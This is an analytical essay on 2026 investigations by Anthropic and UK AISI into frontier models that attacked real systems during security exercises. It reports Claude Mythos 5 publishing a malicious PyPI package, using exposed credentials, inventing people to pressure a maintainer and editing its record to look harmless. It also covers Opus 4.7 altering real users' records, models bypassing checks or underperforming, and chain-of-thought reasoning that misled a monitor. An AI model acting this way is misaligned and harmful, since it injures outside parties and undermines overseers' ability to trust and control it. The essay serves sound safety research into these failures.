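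Kimi falls between these cases. The type checker was a simple block, and Kimi bypassed it in 13 per cent of runs, but the investigators found no good evidence that it was knowingly defying anyone. A model that dislikes tedious work will bypass a check whenever that is easier than doing the job. Developers could discourage this by making the bypass harder or the job easier, for example by fixing most of the old errors first. Neither change would do much to stop a model that aimed to defeat the check.

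Better documentation may be enough to fix R1's problem. The same rewording stopped o3 from underperforming in that test, but if o3 also has the goal of staying deployed or keeping its knowledge, it may underperform again whenever a different prompt puts either at risk.

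## Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems it called simulated

DeepSeek R1 probably misunderstood what its user wanted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 seemed at first to have made a more basic mistake when it attacked real computers in 2026, because it kept writing that the computers were simulated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a security exercise, built by an outside company, in which Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret string. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Mythos 5 found it and spent most of the run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, so that one of the exercise's fictional employees would install it.

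The package was online for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software for threats. One company's system exposed login credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

Anthropic first disclosed the incident, along with two others, on 30 July 2026. It called them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real targets while believing they were part of the simulation. On that account, Mythos 5 did its assigned job on bad information, and the fault lay with the people who had left the connection open.

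That verdict relied on the model's chain of thought, which regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors. When the company later ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, compared with about 50 per cent when the chain of thought was removed.

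By 9 September, Anthropic had run tests that did not rely on the model's own account. The investigators showed the evidence to separate copies of the model, resampled from edited versions of the transcript and examined the model's activations. They concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned in two ways. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. They found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal evidence.

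### How much of the evidence looked real

The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed each result from the run, without any context, to a separate instance of the model. These instances judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three places, or about 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases and did not address the question in the other 27 per cent.

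The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since nobody asked it during the run whether each result looked real. That might explain why it often didn't consider the question, but not why it so often got the answer wrong. A more serious objection is that the separate instances had not read that the exercise was offline. The model had, which gave it good reason to think that even realistic results were simulated.

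Instructions that describe an environment as simulated can justify discounting one sign that it is real, but not a long series of them. Suppose the instructions lead a model to assign a 99 per cent probability to everything it reaches being simulated, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, that probability should still be 98 per cent. After seven independent signs, the probability that its surroundings are real should be 56 per cent, and after ten it should be 91 per cent. In practice, the signs are less independent than this, because an elaborate simulation would fake many of them together. A model could therefore reasonably update more slowly, but each sign should still raise the probability that its surroundings are real.

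The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Its answers got worse as the run went on. About 88 per cent acknowledged a possible effect shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 15 per cent did by its 250th action, and almost none did when it published the package, at around the 1,400th. The figure then jumped to about 40 per cent after the software running the model replaced the long transcript with a summary. The summary presumably contained no new evidence about the internet, so the jump suggests that the accumulated text had been affecting the model's answers.

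Early in the run, the model also remarked that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's software. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

### Whether doubt changed what it did

If a false belief fully explained the model's behavior, that behavior should have changed once the model began to doubt the belief. The investigators tested this at two points in the run. They edited the results just before each point to look more like they came from a real system or from a simulated one, then resampled the next five turns.

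When the model was about to commit to its plan, the added signs of reality raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it took actions outside its intended environment in about 45 per cent of runs whether the evidence looked real, looked fake or was unedited. In one run, it wrote that it had found either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

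The 88 per cent figure measures how often the model mentioned the possibility that the systems were real, not how likely the model thought it was. A model whose estimate of that chance rose from 2 to 10 per cent might mention it every time and still believe it was in a simulation. That false belief would not excuse the attack. A demolition crew that sees a one in ten chance that somebody is in the building has to check first. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though it planned to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of any exercise.

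A plain statement had much more effect. The investigators added one line to a result, saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 more likely stopped to avoid harming somebody than because the line showed that the route was useless. A real repository might have no connection to a fictional employee, but the model had already reasoned that services shared with its target could work as a bridge whether they were real or simulated.

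The investigators also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It never stopped without a reminder, but it stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting. It stopped in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40 per cent when three turns did.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning. The model obeyed the reminder nine times in ten, so it was not determined to ignore the limits of its task, but it had not properly accepted them either, because it dropped them three turns later. This looks like a failure to keep following an instruction during a long task, which supports the malfunction reading, although the same thing could happen if a strong aim to finish took over again as the reminder receded.

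### Private answers and unspoken doubts

Mythos 5 may have privately doubted what it wrote. When the investigators described their question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible real-world harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. This suggests that the model adjusted its answers to its audience. But an invitation to write privately may also encourage speculation, and 73 per cent of the private answers still did not admit possible harm.

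When the model did admit some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it was challenged after putting the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, and it called that number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. As Anthropic points out, contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of a belief. The model might also have made up its explanations when asked, without having any settled belief.

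Two tools for reading activations gave hints of unspoken doubt. A template lens measures how closely a model's activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, activations associated with words such as "perhaps" and "probably" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control text. A natural language autoencoder translates activations into a paragraph. Of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, 44 had translations suggesting that something was real, although the model had not written anything like that nearby.

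Anthropic doesn't treat either result as decisive. The autoencoder can confabulate, meaning it may produce a plausible description of something that isn't in the activations, and the lens only scores single words. A suspicious translation can also have an innocent meaning. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was then writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have described that text. Compared with these tools, Anthropic puts more trust in chains of thought and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

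That caution seems right, particularly since similar tools did not help investigators predict how edits would change ordinary behaviour. It leaves open what Mythos 5 privately believed, but the evidence that its stated belief was unjustified doesn't depend on the answer.

### Other Claude models in similar exercises

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was more careful. The machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet, spent a long time testing whether it was real, and decided it was a complete replica. Separate instances judged 66 per cent of the evidence from this period to be real, while the model had labelled only 31 per cent that way, so its reasoning was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's.

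The research model then broke into a stranger's system, which it took for another competitor's target. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 faced the same choice when, during an exercise about a fictional company, it came across a real one with nearly the same name. It wrote that the website was real but assumed that the site was part of the exercise, and it downloaded and altered users' records. The investigators edited both transcripts to see what would change the outcome.

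| Model | Edit | Result in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% |
| Research model | Company made to look fictional | Stopped in 0% |
| Research model | Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the company in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added record of an established business | Acted against it in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added notice that access is not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by reading |
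| Opus 4.7 | Added note from the operator forbidding access | Acted against it in 0% |

Judging by the first row, the research model's good behaviour looks like luck. But each replay covered at most ten actions, and the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

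Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so signs that it was real made no difference. Its mistake was thinking it had permission, which it rarely questioned. In 75 per cent of its answers it said it was authorised, but whenever the investigators asked who had authorised it, it conceded that nobody had.

In another test, the investigators told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it did so in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. A model that cared above all about getting the secret string would have kept looking, but one that cared about its score might have left, since the instructions promised no penalty.

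In a fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did try to abandon the task after accidentally making its target unreachable. A software fault prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside system that it believed was part of the exercise.

### A second incident, with the internet left on

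UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design. The institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

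In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. A model that took the people involved for characters in an exercise could have deceived them as part of the game, so the deception does not prove that Mythos 5 knew they were real.

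Mistakes in the instructions made some tasks appear impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI notes that this cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the model went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. In August, the institute could not yet say when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

Its follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came out on 23 October. The researchers started from the summary the model had written of its progress just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone real.

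After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement ended the attempt to use PyPI. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the last result the model read before acting. UK AISI put its additions in a summary when the attack was already under way, and the model could then work for up to 50 turns. Since a reminder of scope lost much of its effect within three turns, a fact in an old summary might lose its effect too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), in its account of the October findings, likewise reports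 that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

In UK AISI's experiment, the model acted differently in response to the explicit prohibition, but the facts about the maintainer changed only what it said. Opus 4.7 had similarly ignored evidence that the company was real but obeyed a note that forbade access.

Other models showed the same gap between words and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. As with o3's hacks, the models may also not have considered the harm until somebody asked. Depending on the model, 43 to 89 per cent of the runs with an attack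 contained no explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

### Bad arguments that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model took a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that an AI was running the project, but many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so its designers must control the maintainer. This argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

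Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that the model probably engages in motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion it needs to finish its task influences how it reads the evidence.

The one-sidedness is meaningful but may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers compiled their list from answers they had seen, and bad arguments that the maintainer was real would have been easier to overlook because that conclusion was correct.

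### Why newer models behaved better

UK AISI then built 100 simulated security exercises to see how often models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. Among newer Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. The rate rose across successive OpenAI models, from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra usually wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may be a weaker guide to how it would act on the real internet.

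Anthropic had found a smaller improvement in its own simulations in September. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and used an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 scored 1 per cent in one test and 31 per cent in another, which is a reason to trust the ranking of the models more than the rates.

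According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI says the newer models may simply have been cautious because they recognised a test. In only 2 per cent of its runs on the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested. The newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

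A simulated exercise can make a model look worse or better than it would be in reality. The model may be more willing to attack a target it thinks is simulated, but it has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

Anthropic's best evidence for its explanation comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. It took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it further with more alignment environments, which include impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same point without the extra environments, scored about 4.1. Anthropic had excluded some early versions of these environments from Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they would make the model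 lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

This comparison is better than one between different generations of models, which differ in many ways. It still doesn't settle the dispute, because the scores come from simulated scenarios, and a model trained on impossible tasks may learn to recognise another impossible task as a test. Anthropic could check this by measuring how often each version suspects a test, and whether the difference in bias remains in the runs where neither suspects one.

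Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, for an independent investigation of the four earlier incidents. UK AISI has arranged to share the transcripts of its own incident with METR for review.

### A faulty belief or an aim to finish

If biased reasoning were only a defect in forming beliefs, the malfunction reading would be right. Mythos 5 would have the goal of avoiding harm to people but fail to notice when it was about to cause it. Its response to the plain statement fits this reading. The one-sided errors could fit it too, since a defect can push errors in one direction, as when a faulty thermometer always reads low. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks its models may have become inclined to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. The incident would then be partly due to an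 assumption that was usually correct in training but wrong on the real internet.

A fixed tendency to say "simulated" explains less about the other models. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real and decided the target was in scope. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise. The models reached different conclusions, but each conclusion allowed the model to continue with the task, which suggests that the aim of finishing it influenced what they concluded.

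The different-goal reading goes too far if it treats finishing the task as Mythos 5's dominant aim. The model gave up the PyPI route when it learned that the route was real, and it looked for a simulated substitute. It would have had no reason to do either if it had put finishing above everything else. Mythos 5 seems to have had some aversion to harming real people, but only enough to stop it when it could not explain away the evidence that its target was real.

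People do something similar. A woman who has driven to a wedding and drunk three glasses of wine persuades herself that she is under the legal limit. She wouldn't drive if a breathalyser proved her wrong, but she doesn't look for one. Her eyesight and arithmetic are fine, and she doesn't want to break the law, but her wish to get home determines which evidence she accepts. If a mistake means causing harm without realising it, she has made a mistake that she helped to bring about.

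This third explanation fits the evidence on Mythos 5 better than either of the others alone. It combines a failure in weighing evidence with an aim that explains which way the failure goes. Improving the model's ability to recognise the real internet would therefore not be enough, and the separate instances already had that ability.

It is less clear whether the bias served a function that training had reinforced. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach conclusions partly because acting on them helps to complete tasks. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in training, including one in which Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card without clear permission on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. But milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4 to 2.0 per cent of episodes during its training, which we would not expect if training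 consistently rewarded them. Anthropic found no single root cause.

The main alternative explanation to motivated reasoning is momentum. A model that has written hundreds of times that its surroundings are simulated may keep writing it for consistency, without any aim influencing its judgement. The incidents don't show which explanation is right, because the conclusion the model kept repeating was also the convenient one.

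Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a harmless task in which the convenient conclusion is that something is real. Suppose a model has to book a venue by five o'clock and can do so only if the booking site is live, but the evidence is mixed on whether the site is live or a mock-up. A model with a fixed tendency to assume a simulation would call the site a mock-up, while motivated reasoning would lead it to call the site live. The researchers could then start some runs from a transcript in which the model has repeatedly called the site a mock-up. Momentum would be the better explanation if the model kept saying so, and motivated reasoning would be if it soon found reasons to think the site was live.
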